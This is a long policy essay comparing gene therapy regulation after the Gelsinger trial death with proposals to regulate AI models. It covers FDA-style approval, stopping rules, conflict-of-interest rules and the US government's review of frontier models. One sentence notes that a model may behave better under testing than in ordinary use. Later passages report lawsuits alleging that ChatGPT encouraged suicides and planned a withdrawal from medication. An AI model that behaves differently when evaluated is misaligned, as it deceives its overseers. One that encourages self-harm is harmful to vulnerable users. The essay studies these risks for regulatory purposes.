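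Hanna and colleagues suggest that Glybera's approval still encouraged companies to invest in the field, and they count 521 new trials from 2012 to 2015. The approval cannot explain all of these, since a trial takes a long time to prepare and some must have been under way before the decision. The journalist Alex Philippidis reported that the number of companies developing gene therapies grew from 69 in 2014 to 255 in 2018. Clinical Trials Arena, an industry news site, found the largest increase in new trials in 2017 and 2018 and credited Kymriah's approval with raising sponsors' confidence.

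Funding for the years just after 1999 is harder to trace. Live Science reports that public and private money dried up but gives no amounts. GlaxoSmithKline was paying for vector research in Wilson's laboratory within a decade of Gelsinger's death, so the money did not dry up completely. The clearest signs of a surge in investment come after 2012, once a treatment had reached the market. Investment therefore seems to have expanded the recovery more than it started it. Investors multiplied the number of trials after a few treatments had succeeded, though someone had to pay for those first treatments while success was still doubtful.

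Investment in gene therapy now rises and falls with each quarter's news. Citeline reports that 20 young companies working on gene, cell and RNA therapies raised a total of about $500 million in the second quarter of 2026, 29 percent more than in the previous quarter. Sales have been less encouraging, and medical need alone evidently does not guarantee a market. Many gene therapies cost more than a million dollars, few have sold well, and BioMarin withdrew its hemophilia treatment.

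### Wilson's view and the new vectors

In an interview for Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), Wilson called Gelsinger's death "a precipitating event" in a field that was "just going to encounter a difficult time" anyway. In his view, researchers of the 1990s, himself included, were drawn in by the simplicity of the idea and did not realize that they knew too little to test it in people.

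Wilson has an obvious interest in this view, since it makes his trial the trigger for the collapse and not the underlying cause. But the NIH's panel, which had no such interest, reached much the same diagnosis four years before the death. The French leukemia cases also support him. They involved a different virus and a different kind of harm, and they would have shaken the field even if no one had died in the Penn trial.

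After 1999, Wilson's laboratory looked for a better carrier and worked on adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which despite their name belong to a different family from adenoviruses. AAVs are small and tend to provoke a weaker immune reaction. By 2009 the laboratory had identified 120 new AAVs that could evade the immune system more easily, and Wilson had sent them to 700 investigators around the world. Live Science reports that he has since helped to develop several gene therapy products, including one for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

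Trials changed more slowly than this suggests. AAVs had carried the genes in only 19 trials by January 2004 and in 155 by the end of 2015. They were used in about one in ten of the trials added between those dates. Adenoviruses, the type of virus that killed Gelsinger, were used in about one in five, so researchers had not abandoned them. Most gene therapy trials were for cancer, where doctors may inject a virus straight into a tumor and may want a strong immune response.

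The change is much clearer among the treatments that succeeded. Glybera and Luxturna both used an AAV. Surgeons inject Luxturna, the first therapy of its kind to win American approval, into the eye, which is small and needs far less virus than the liver. More than a third of the products on Citeline's list are immune cells that technicians engineer outside the body to attack a patient's cancer. This method avoids putting large amounts of virus into the bloodstream, the danger that killed Gelsinger. Stricter oversight cannot explain this pattern, because the rules also applied to adenovirus trials, which produced no similar run of successes for inherited liver disease.

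Gene editing came too late to start the recovery. In 2012, researchers developed CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in 2023. But gene editing probably added to the later growth, as RSRT argues.

The vector explanation also has a weakness, because oversight may have affected the time, money and volunteers that scientists needed to learn which vectors worked. For about ten years regulators barred and then restricted Wilson's work with human volunteers, and his laboratory turned to the basic research that he later said should have come first. The sanctions may have pushed some effort towards the problem that most needed solving, though he might have done this research anyway, and one career is weak evidence.

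### Patients who waited

Caution also harms people, although they are harder to identify than a volunteer who dies in a trial. Babies with severe OTC deficiency kept dying after the Penn trial closed. Live Science reports that scientists first treated the disorder successfully with gene therapy in 2021, 22 years after Gelsinger's infusion.

Not all of that delay harmed patients. Waiting hurts patients only if the treatment would have worked, and the vectors of 1999 had done almost nothing for most inherited diseases. A more permissive regulator could have allowed more adenovirus infusions into the liver, but there is little reason to think they would have cured many babies. The strongest counterexample is children with severe immune deficiencies, because gene therapy was already helping them and the alternative for many was a bone marrow transplant from a poorly matched donor. The American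 and European gene therapy societies made this argument when critics attacked the field after the leukemia cases. For those children, a long pause could have caused more deaths than it prevented.

Peter Marks, who led the FDA center that reviews gene therapies before joining the drug company Eli Lilly, thinks caution is now the larger problem. He told a conference in May 2026 that about 28 gene therapies were available, though there were more than 10,000 rare diseases (Harris, 2026, *Dr. Peter Marks On Why Gene Therapy May Need A New Regulatory Playbook*). He said treating another couple of hundred diseases would take about 600 years at the current pace. He did not want regulators to deny 95 percent of children a potentially effective therapy in order to spare 5 percent an ineffective one.

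Marks's employer would benefit from looser rules, but his argument about rare diseases is sound. Nobody can run a conventional randomized trial when only 20 people in the country have the disease. His 95-to-5 comparison is less persuasive because it leaves out therapies that cause serious harm. Even an ineffective therapy can do lasting damage, since a patient who develops antibodies to its vector may be unable to receive a better treatment that uses the same vector.

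### The FDA's faster routes

The FDA has been moving in the direction Marks wants. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing drug that scientists had designed in a few months for his particular mutation. He had CPS1 deficiency, which, like Gelsinger's disease, prevents the liver from clearing ammonia. Harris reports that KJ was thriving at the age of two. No company could run a separate trial and approval process for every such child.

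The agency's answer is a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments that target a known genetic cause. It allows the FDA to approve a treatment based on a small number of patients if there is good evidence that the treatment corrected the fault and that the patients improved. The framework was still a draft in April 2026, when two Penn bioethicists submitted the comments published as Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). Another draft that year covered how developers of gene-editing treatments could reuse existing scientific knowledge. Companies wanted the FDA to extend it to other cell and gene therapies, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to expand prior knowledge guidance*.

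On October 27, 2026 the agency went further with FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), a draft that Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*, reported the next day. At present each version of a treatment may need its own application for permission to sell it. The draft would let one application cover many versions that correct the same gene. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, from Michigan's biotechnology trade association, explains how this would work:

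- The developer defines in advance which parts of the treatment may vary, such as the guide RNA, the molecule that directs the editing tool to a patient's mutation.
- A new version within those limits counts as a manufacturing change. It may not need a new clinical trial if existing evidence supports it.
- The developer must still test each combination of guide and editing tool for unintended edits.
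- Widening the limits requires the FDA's approval beforehand, and a fundamental change may require a new application.

The proposal relies on judging which small changes are safe, and Wilson's team probably made that kind of judgment wrongly when it trusted its redesigned adenovirus to be much safer than older versions. The FDA's draft guards against such a mistake by fixing the limits early and keeping some tests for every version. However, it does not establish that laboratory results will predict what happens in patients, and it leaves trial design open. The draft is not binding, and the comment period closed on November 27.

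In practice the FDA has been erratic. It approved Kresladi, for a severe immune deficiency, in March 2026, but Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Q1 2026 Sector Snapshot* (2026) complained of "surprising" rejections and delays in the same quarter. The FDA told uniQure that comparing early trial results with patients outside the trial was not enough to support approval of its treatment for Huntington's disease. According to insights.bio's *Industry Insights* (2026), the agency strongly recommended a randomized trial in which some patients would undergo sham surgery. The official in charge of gene therapy, Vinay Prasad, was due to leave in April, and uniQure later decided to apply after all, which BioPharma Dive attributed to major shifts at the agency. Marks said that companies mainly asked for consistency. They can plan more easily around a strict standard than one that changes with the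 staff.

### How much credit the reforms deserve

Some critics doubt that there was much reform to credit for the field's recovery. Steinbrook points out that by 2007 Gelsinger's death had led to no new federal laws or regulations. Changes came instead through guidance, closer monitoring and the policies of individual universities. In *Eight Years after Jesse's Death, Are Human Research Subjects Any Safer?* (Gelsinger and Shamoo, 2008), Jesse's father and the research ethicist Adil Shamoo answered no. They estimated that about 30 percent of studies on people escaped federal rules, whereas federal law covered every experiment on animals. They also judged that existing federal oversight offered little protection.

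The gap in coverage hardly affected gene therapy, because the FDA already had authority over every such trial. Regulators could also have made volunteers safer without new laws, by enforcing the rules that Penn's researchers had broken. The number of trials doesn't show whether they did. Finding out would require comparing the rate of serious injuries per volunteer before and after 1999, adjusting for changes in doses, diseases and vectors.

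The best argument for the reforms is that later accidents did not make the field collapse. Regulators paused trials after the leukemia cases and then let many continue, and the number of new trials each year passed its 1999 level by 2008. Patients have died in several gene therapy studies in recent years, yet regulators approved eight products in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. A system that can stop one dangerous trial while letting others continue would produce this record. But so would treatments that have begun to work, because patients and investors will accept more risk when they can see a benefit.

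The reforms probably deserve modest credit for keeping trials acceptable while scientists solved the underlying problem, and very little for solving it. Gene therapy's history does not support the claim that oversight will make an industry grow, so a legislator who wants to copy the reforms for AI should defend them as protection against harm. The history also does not support the claim that one death and the rules that follow can shut down a technology for a decade.

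## How to judge whether a medical rule will work for AI

A rule that protected volunteers in gene therapy trials may not protect people exposed to an AI model. Medical rules rely on facts about medicine, such as that a drug stays the same from one patient to the next, and some of those facts do not hold for software. Anyone who wants to apply a medical rule to AI should find out which facts it relies on before asking how well it worked in medicine.

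Carpenter and Ezell (2024) did this in *An FDA for AI?* for the most ambitious such proposal, an agency that would license frontier models as the FDA licenses drugs. Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard who has written a history of the FDA.

### What approval regulation relies on

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for the FDA's method. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take a further step, such as selling it. A rule that only requires testing does not count as approval regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since repealed, made developers report some test results, but no official had to approve anything based on those results.

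When a regulator can block a product based on its test results, companies run more tests, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they would demand of themselves. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Most of the system's cost comes from the experiments, and little from the agency's decision.

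The system works in medicine partly because the FDA can identify the molecule it is judging and the company responsible for it. It also helps that doctors know from long experience which harms to look for and have standard ways of measuring common ones, such as liver damage. A company can hardly run a trial in secret, because hospitals and funding agencies know about it. Selling an unapproved drug is also difficult, since insurers are unlikely to pay for it.

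### Where frontier models fit badly

The first difficulty is defining the product, because developers and their customers constantly alter AI models. They may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new data, or add software that lets it use tools. Either change can make the model more capable and therefore more dangerous, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. Evidence would also be much harder to pool. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients with a hip implant because the implants are alike, whereas incident reports about an AI model may involve many altered versions of it.

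A model can also be dangerous before it is released. A drug that fails in trials is shelved, and few people would want to steal it, but thieves could copy an unreleased model's weights and use them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs, as well as releases, should need regulators' approval.

Carpenter and Ezell put even more stress on uncertainty about harm. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. AI regulators may be worse off, because some of the harms may not have occurred to anyone. Red-teaming helps only so far, since testers tend to look for failures they have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis likewise left out a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use. But Carpenter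 and Ezell also warn that regulators should not automatically choose the harshest rule just because they can imagine the end of the world.

On this point, gene therapy is more like AI than ordinary drugs are. Penn's researchers were watching for liver damage and did not foresee the immune reaction that killed Gelsinger. That reaction harmed one person, but an unforeseen harm from AI could spread. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, so a country that bans the drug protects its own patients. But a dangerous model in one country can harm people in another, and strict rules in one place may drive developers to a place with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicine.

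Someone also has to check that developers carry out the tests. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its demands once a drug is on sale. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies on the drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. Close supervision can also take many people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing similar. But training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators could detect it from the data centers involved.

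### What could still work

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. Drug regulation itself began without a veto. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect and remove medicines only after they went on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Crises prompted these changes, but regulators also needed advances in pharmacology and statistics.

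AI regulators could likewise start with registration and reporting, and use what they learn to decide how to define a model and which tests are informative. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one such sequence. Developers would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would have to submit evidence that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually they might need permission to begin.

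Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that going slowly is dangerous because the worst harms may come first and be hard to recover from. Merlin Stein, who co-wrote a study of the FDA for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Hendrix in *An FDA for AI?* (2023) that "we don't have a hundred years for AI."

### Five conditions for borrowing a rule

Gene therapy is also subject to rules other than approval, such as consent forms and stopping rules, and judging whether those would work for AI takes a broader list of conditions. The five below are this reference's own synthesis of Carpenter and Ezell's analysis and the gene therapy record.

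1. Someone can identify the people at risk, and those people can refuse. Informed consent is empty without this.
2. The product is defined and stable. Otherwise an approval, or a test result, may apply to something that no longer exists.
3. People can notice harm and trace it to its cause. Incident reports and stopping rules are of little use if nobody can tell which events count.
4. Someone can limit exposure and reverse it. Dose escalation relied on the limits, because the researchers could not take a vector back out of a volunteer.
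5. An authority has both the information and the power to act. In the Penn trial the FDA had the power, but some of the information reached it late or not at all.

Judging a proposed AI rule means working out which of these conditions it depends on and checking whether they hold for the kind of AI it would cover. If a condition is missing, the law can sometimes create it. For example, the FDA knows about drug trials partly because companies must register a drug with the agency before testing it in people. Similarly, the FDA's October 2026 draft on gene editing deals with changeable products by making the developer specify in advance which parts may vary. An AI law could require the same. If no law could create the condition, the drafter needs another way to achieve the rule's purpose.

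### One infusion and one model update

Suppose a developer updates a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, and compare this with Gelsinger's infusion.

The doctors knew exactly who was at risk, and Gelsinger could have refused until the infusion began, although the researchers had not told him about the sick monkeys. The chatbot's users can also leave, if they notice that it has changed, but other people it affects have no such choice. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out that the people who use an AI system are often not those it affects most. Employers, banks and police forces use AI on others, who may never learn of it. A hospital cannot refuse the risk that a stranger will use the updated model to break into its computers.

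Gelsinger's vector came from a particular batch, which investigators could test after his death to rule out contamination. The researchers kept revising the protocol around it, but an update to an AI model changes the product itself. Businesses that build the model into their services may then combine it with instructions and software that the developer never tested. Last month's evaluation is good evidence about this month's version only if the changes do not affect safety, which is hard to know without testing again.

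Gelsinger was in a hospital, where doctors saw within a day that something was wrong. Nobody observes a chatbot's users that closely. Even when someone reports a death, the cause may remain in dispute, as it has in recent lawsuits.

A rule that relies on withdrawing a product could work better for many AI models than it did for gene therapy, provided someone notices the harm in time. The Penn team treated one volunteer at a time, which protected everyone who would have come after Gelsinger but could not help him once the virus was in his body. An AI developer may expose all its users within days, but it can restore the old version on its own computers, unless the model is open-weight. Restoring it does not undo harm already done, such as a theft of data.

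The FDA had the authority to halt the Penn trial but did not use it. The US government's authority over a model update is less settled, and it has no routine right to see the developer's results. AI medical devices fall in between. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's oversight of them as strong, because the agency can order recalls and withdraw permission to sell. Most of these devices are narrow systems that reviewers can still assess. Once a device is on sale, however, the FDA depends heavily on what manufacturers choose to report.

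### Tracing a death to a chatbot

In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to take her own life (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). The mother blames the chatbot's design, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

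Investigators could learn what killed Gelsinger by examining his body, but an autopsy cannot show why a chatbot user took her own life. Saved conversations may show exactly what the chatbot wrote, a more precise record of exposure than doctors often have. However, a court would also need to know what she would have done if the chatbot had answered differently, and the conversations cannot show that.

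Existing illness makes it harder to tell whether a chatbot caused harm. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. People with the disorder can become manic without using a chatbot, so the defense can attribute his mania to the illness. Penn's researchers avoided a similar difficulty by treating adults with mild disease instead of dying newborns, but developers of public chatbots do not select their users this way.

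Some cases are easier to trace. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If she followed such a schedule, much of the remaining dispute would be medical, and doctors have evidence about what happens when patients stop taking these drugs.

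Autopsies also have limits. Gelsinger's did not show why he reacted so much worse than the woman treated before him, and it could not establish whether Penn was at fault.

Regulators do not have to settle each case, and they might learn more from rates. In an invented example, 10 in every 100,000 users would take their own lives in a given year anyway, and an update raises this by 5 percent. Among 200 million users, the number of deaths would rise from 20,000 to 21,000. Nobody could say which 1,000 deaths the update had caused, and every family's lawsuit might fail. Researchers could detect the increase by comparing people who received the update with similar people who did not, if they could link chatbot use to death records. Incident reports alone would not be enough, because deaths that the update caused would look much like the others.

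### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Supporters of an FDA-style system often value the information it produces as much as its power to block products. Experts on the FDA and AI convened by the AI Now Institute noted that the drug industry was largely opaque before the agency existed. The FDA made companies do research and document it, and a field of expertise grew up around the results. The experts thought approval before sale was potentially the strongest point at which to intervene, because companies then have the most reason to cooperate. They also wanted developers to show their products' benefits, since weighing harms against benefits requires evidence of both.

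Another attraction of FDA-style approval is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. Connor Dunlop, Stein's co-author, told Hendrix that Britain's AI institute had secured early access to models but had to find the dangers itself, whereas a drug company has to show the FDA that its product is safe and effective. Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026).

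Opponents of FDA-style approval for AI point to patients who died waiting for drugs. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it reached Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. The public blames officials when a drug does harm but rarely when one comes late, which gives officials good reason to be too cautious. A frontier model has far more uses than a drug, so holding it back could slow medical research, cybersecurity and many other fields at once. Large developers could also afford a long approval process better than startups could.

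The essay overstates the delay by comparing the 10 to 15 years a typical drug needs with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often lasts. The drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of research as well as the FDA's review. Even so, a three-month review would take up 20 to 30 percent of the AI model's life. That is a real drawback, although most users would still have the previous model in the meantime.

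The critics add that AI models generate speech, and that the US Constitution restricts the government's power to block speech in advance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a general approval system would be constitutional. Marketing a product triggers the FDA's rules. AI Now's experts suggested that regulators could reduce the constitutional problem by controlling a product's sale instead.

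The critics' strongest argument concerns general-purpose use. A drug company claims that its product treats a particular disease, and a trial can test that claim. The AI Now Institute accepts that makers of general-purpose AI seldom make such specific claims, and its experts thought FDA-style rules would suit particular applications better than the underlying models. Requiring a frontier model to be "proven safe" means little until someone specifies the harms. Regulators could more plausibly ask a developer to show that its model would not substantially help someone build a biological weapon, because developers already test for that.

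The Trump administration has sent conflicting signals about whether to regulate AI the way the FDA regulates drugs. Its chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said it was considering releasing advanced models only once they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug," but the White House chief of staff then played this down. On July 3, 2026, the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI" and that a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of progress. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) notes that the government had forced Anthropic to pull a model only weeks before.

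Krishnan's description was correct by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, but the government already had both halves of approval regulation, testing and the power to block a release, but separately. Officials had blocked models without a published standard. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that June's voluntary testing scheme gave them no authority to block a launch. With the two halves separate, AI developers lack the incentive that makes the FDA's system work, because good test results do not earn them permission to release.

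Congress had not joined the two by early October. Stan reported that the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asked senators for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, while leaving states free to go further. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks had stalled by late September. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked a separate attempt by Senator Mark Warner.

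### What one case can prove

Gene therapy is a single case, which can disprove a general claim more easily than it can support one. The Penn trial disproves the idea that a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous experiment will do so in time. Similarly, Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once regulated drugs more loosely than the United States but then moved toward the American standard, contrary to the common prediction that countries will compete by weakening their rules.

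A single case can also show how a safeguard fails. At Penn, the researchers continued past the stopping point they had set, and the FDA let them keep enrolling volunteers. People drafting a stopping rule for AI can plan for the same failure without knowing how common it is.

But the gene therapy case cannot show how often safeguards fail. It also cannot show how much the reforms achieved, because they overlapped with the leukemia cases and the search for better vectors. Choosing gene therapy also introduces a bias, because its recovery is part of what makes it interesting. A technology that never recovered might suggest different lessons. Drafters also cannot assume that rules improve with age, since Carpenter and Ezell found no evidence that regulation becomes steadily more efficient. Other industries are a useful check, and AI Now's experts thought that financial regulation might be a better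 guide to the risks of general-purpose models.

The largest gap in gene therapy's history as a guide to AI is the scale of harm. Each of its accidents harmed one patient or a small group, and regulators could pause, investigate and change the next trial. Expecting AI accidents to be no worse would be what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has happened already. Someone drafting an AI rule can learn from gene therapy how to respond to a single death, but almost nothing about how to handle a failure that harms very large numbers of people before anyone can respond.

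## Independent review and conflicts of interest

James Wilson developed the vector for the Pennsylvania trial, sponsored the trial, and owned part of a company that hoped to sell the results. Even an honest person in that position can judge his own plans too favorably. Medical researchers must therefore show their plans to people who will not profit from them. AI developers also test products they hope to sell, but the checks on their work are newer and mostly voluntary.

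### The RAC's vote on the Pennsylvania trial

The RAC approved the protocol in December 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Steinbrook quotes one reviewer who would have preferred to use an ordinary intravenous infusion and to enroll severely ill children instead of mildly ill adults. The researchers agreed only to the infusion, and the FDA later reversed that change without anyone telling the RAC.

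The RAC's loss of its power to approve trials came too late to explain this. The committee still had that power when it voted and when the first volunteer received the vector in April 1997. It lost the last of its approval authority that October, according to NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), the report of the working group that the agency appointed after Gelsinger's death. The members could have refused the protocol but chose not to. They could also have objected to the FDA's change if they had known about it.

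The RAC's members and the FDA's reviewers both wanted to keep volunteers safe, but they reached opposite conclusions about how to infuse the virus. They had no procedure for resolving the disagreement together. Nobody knows whether an intravenous infusion would have saved Gelsinger, since it would also have sent the virus through his bloodstream.

In May 2000 the FDA had 206 active gene therapy applications, and sponsors submitted more than 900 changes to the approved plans each year. A committee that met four times a year could not have reconsidered them all. But the NIH could have required researchers to bring the committee any change to a feature it had specifically debated, such as the route of infusion.

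### How the RAC lost its power

In the early 1990s almost every gene therapy trial set a precedent, so the RAC examined each one. By 1995 it had recommended 113 for approval. Harold Varmus, the NIH's director, then asked an outside committee what the RAC should do next. The committee concluded that gene therapy had been reasonably safe so far and that the RAC's case-by-case review duplicated the FDA's. The NIH dropped full review of routine trials in 1995, and in 1997 it stopped requiring the RAC's approval for any trial.

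The RAC still discussed trials that raised new questions, about 10 percent of those it received, but researchers no longer had to wait for its advice before enrolling volunteers.

In February 2000, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee why so many researchers had failed to report injuries to the NIH. According to California Healthline's *Senate Hearing Investigates Violations* (2000), he said they had stopped taking the RAC seriously once it lost its authority, which he dated to a reorganization in 1996. The NIH's working group largely agreed. It thought the loss of authority had made people less willing to serve on the RAC and had suggested to researchers that its recommendations were unimportant. The RAC had also lost its best way of setting policy, which was to approve some kinds of trial and refuse others.

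Walters's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Wilson's team also failed to promptly send the FDA its results from the sick monkeys, even though the FDA had never lost its power to stop a trial. Giving a reviewer that power evidently does not guarantee that researchers will tell it everything.

The working group did not ask the NIH to restore the veto. When it pressed RAC members, they mainly wanted an assurance that nobody would enter a novel trial before they had reviewed it. The NIH had no legal power to hold up a trial, but a hospital's biosafety committee did, so the working group proposed that this committee could not give final approval until the RAC had finished its review. Researchers who rejected the RAC's advice would have to explain why in a public response, with copies to the FDA and the local committees. The NIH adopted the rule on timing in October 2000.

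### Why the NIH closed the review

In 2013 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, recommended that the RAC review only exceptional trials. In August 2018 the heads of the NIH and the FDA proposed ending the RAC's review of individual trials altogether, and the NIH did so in April 2019. The NIH also renamed the RAC and gave it the broader job of advising on emerging biotechnologies.

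The NIH cut back the RAC twice, both times largely because its work duplicated the FDA's and gene therapy no longer seemed so unusual. The evidence for cutting back was much better the second time. In 1995, a clean record among about 600 people revealed little about what would happen at higher doses, and Gelsinger died four years later. By 2019, researchers had three decades of results, and the FDA had approved several gene therapies.

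Legislators who create a special body to review AI models should therefore decide at the start what evidence would justify closing it. That evidence should show that an ordinary regulator can take over, not just that a few years have passed without a disaster. The NIH could end the RAC's review without leaving trials unregulated because the FDA already had authority over every gene therapy trial, but no American agency has comparable authority over frontier models.

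Closure had a drawback even in gene therapy, because it ended the routine public discussion of novel trials, and the FDA reviews applications in confidence. Losing that discussion matters less once most trials raise familiar questions, but it is hard to know when frontier AI will reach that point. A new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, so a good record with older models is limited reassurance about the next one.

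### Wilson's stake in Genovo

Wilson helped found Genovo in 1992, and the company had the right to market his gene therapy discoveries. By 1999 it was paying his institute at Penn more than $4 million a year, a substantial part of the institute's budget. Wilson and his immediate family owned 30 percent of Genovo, and the university owned 3.2 percent. Penn wanted to earn more from its professors' inventions, and the head of its technology transfer office told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 1998 that the university was "looking for some home runs."

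Penn had recognized the conflict early. In December 1994 its technology transfer office asked the medical school's conflict of interest committee to examine Wilson's position. According to minutes from February 1995, the committee asked how Wilson could assure the university that his stake would not affect his decisions. The draft minutes also included a question about how Penn could avoid liability if a patient died from a product it had studied, but the final version omitted it.

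In 1995, the committee chose to manage the conflict and let Wilson keep his stake. It recommended making his shares nonvoting and barring him from Genovo's scientific advisory board. These measures limited Wilson's influence over the company but did little to reduce the risk that the value of his shares would influence how he ran the research.

In August 2000, less than a year after Gelsinger's death, the Seattle company Targeted Genetics agreed to buy Genovo. Wilson was to receive stock then worth about $13.5 million, and Penn was to receive about $1.4 million worth. The share price later plummeted, so both may have ended up with much less.

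No evidence connects this money to Gelsinger's death. Wilson said that potential financial gain had played no part in any clinical decision, and Penn said that Wilson did not recruit volunteers, obtain their consent or treat them. But he was deeply involved in the animal studies, the changes to the protocol and the analysis of the results, and bias in that work could also endanger volunteers.

Steinbrook adds that once these interests existed, neither Wilson nor Penn could effectively answer the charge that they had pursued the research for profit. The consent form disclosed their financial interest, but disclosure could not solve this problem. Conflict rules therefore serve not only to prevent bias but also to give outsiders a reason to believe a researcher who says a treatment is safe.

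### The rules that followed

The outside panel that Penn's president appointed in 2000 advised against letting investigators or the university hold shares in such ventures, even if the shares had no practical effect. It distinguished investments in new therapies from investments in fields such as computer technology, "which involve no responsibility for patient care." Plaintiffs now blame chatbots for deaths, which makes that distinction harder to draw.

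In April 2003, Penn introduced a stricter policy that barred faculty members running a clinical trial from serving as a director or officer of the sponsor, owning a proprietary interest in the product, or holding significant equity in the sponsor. Any equity in a private company counted as significant. For a public company, the limit was $10,000 or 5 percent of the shares. The ban lasted through the trial and for a year afterwards, though the university could grant exceptions in "compelling circumstances."

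The American Society of Gene Therapy had already revised its rule in 2000. It told researchers not to hold shares in a trial's sponsor if they were directly responsible for selecting patients, obtaining consent or managing care. Penn's policy would have covered Wilson's stake in Genovo unless the university made an exception. The society's rule might not have covered him, because by Penn's account he did none of those three things. A similar rule should also cover the people who design the tests and interpret the results.

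Federal officials were more cautious. In 2004, after years of deliberation, the Department of Health and Human Services published guidance that asked institutions, review boards and investigators to consider whether financial ties might harm volunteers. The health policy scholar David Blumenthal pointed out that the recommendations were heavily qualified and had no regulatory force.

The dispute was about whether to manage such conflicts or remove them. Marcia Angell, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, wanted to eliminate them as far as possible because she thought patients should not have to wonder about a researcher's motives. Opponents thought a general ban would block important research, since companies often pay to turn a discovery into a treatment. Penn's policy is a workable compromise because it prohibits the conflict by default but lets the researcher argue for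 an exception.

### Government review of AI models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." Developers can volunteer such models for a government review of up to 30 days, and those that do may also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive the models next. A summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, reports that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days. The White House had postponed signing that version over concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness.

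White House staff showed the resulting framework to selected companies on August 4. It covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and explicitly places no restriction on open models after release. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework did not clearly define state-of-the-art capability or national security risk, both of which a model needed to qualify. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. While it was under way, the developer would have to keep the model in a secure environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it.

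The White House did not plan to publish the AI model evaluation framework, and companies it had not invited could not learn what was in it. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

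The RAC after 1997 also lacked the power to refuse trials, but it met in public, and Paul Gelsinger changed his mind about his son's doctors at one of its meetings. A parent worried about an AI model has no such meeting to attend and cannot find out whether officials tested the model.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. Developers could train their models to pass a published test, and detailed results might help attackers. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the threshold for review, the names of the models they examined and a summary of their conclusions. The FDA and the RAC had a similar arrangement for years, in which the FDA reviewed confidentially and the RAC reviewed in public.

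### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the group that tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1, also reviews developers' own reports on how dangerous their models are. This is more like the RAC's reading of a protocol than a laboratory test. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, and separated the public evidence it had used from what Anthropic had shared privately. In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of models automating AI research. It issued an original and an updated version of this review, and expected Anthropic to make the changes to its public report that the update anticipated.

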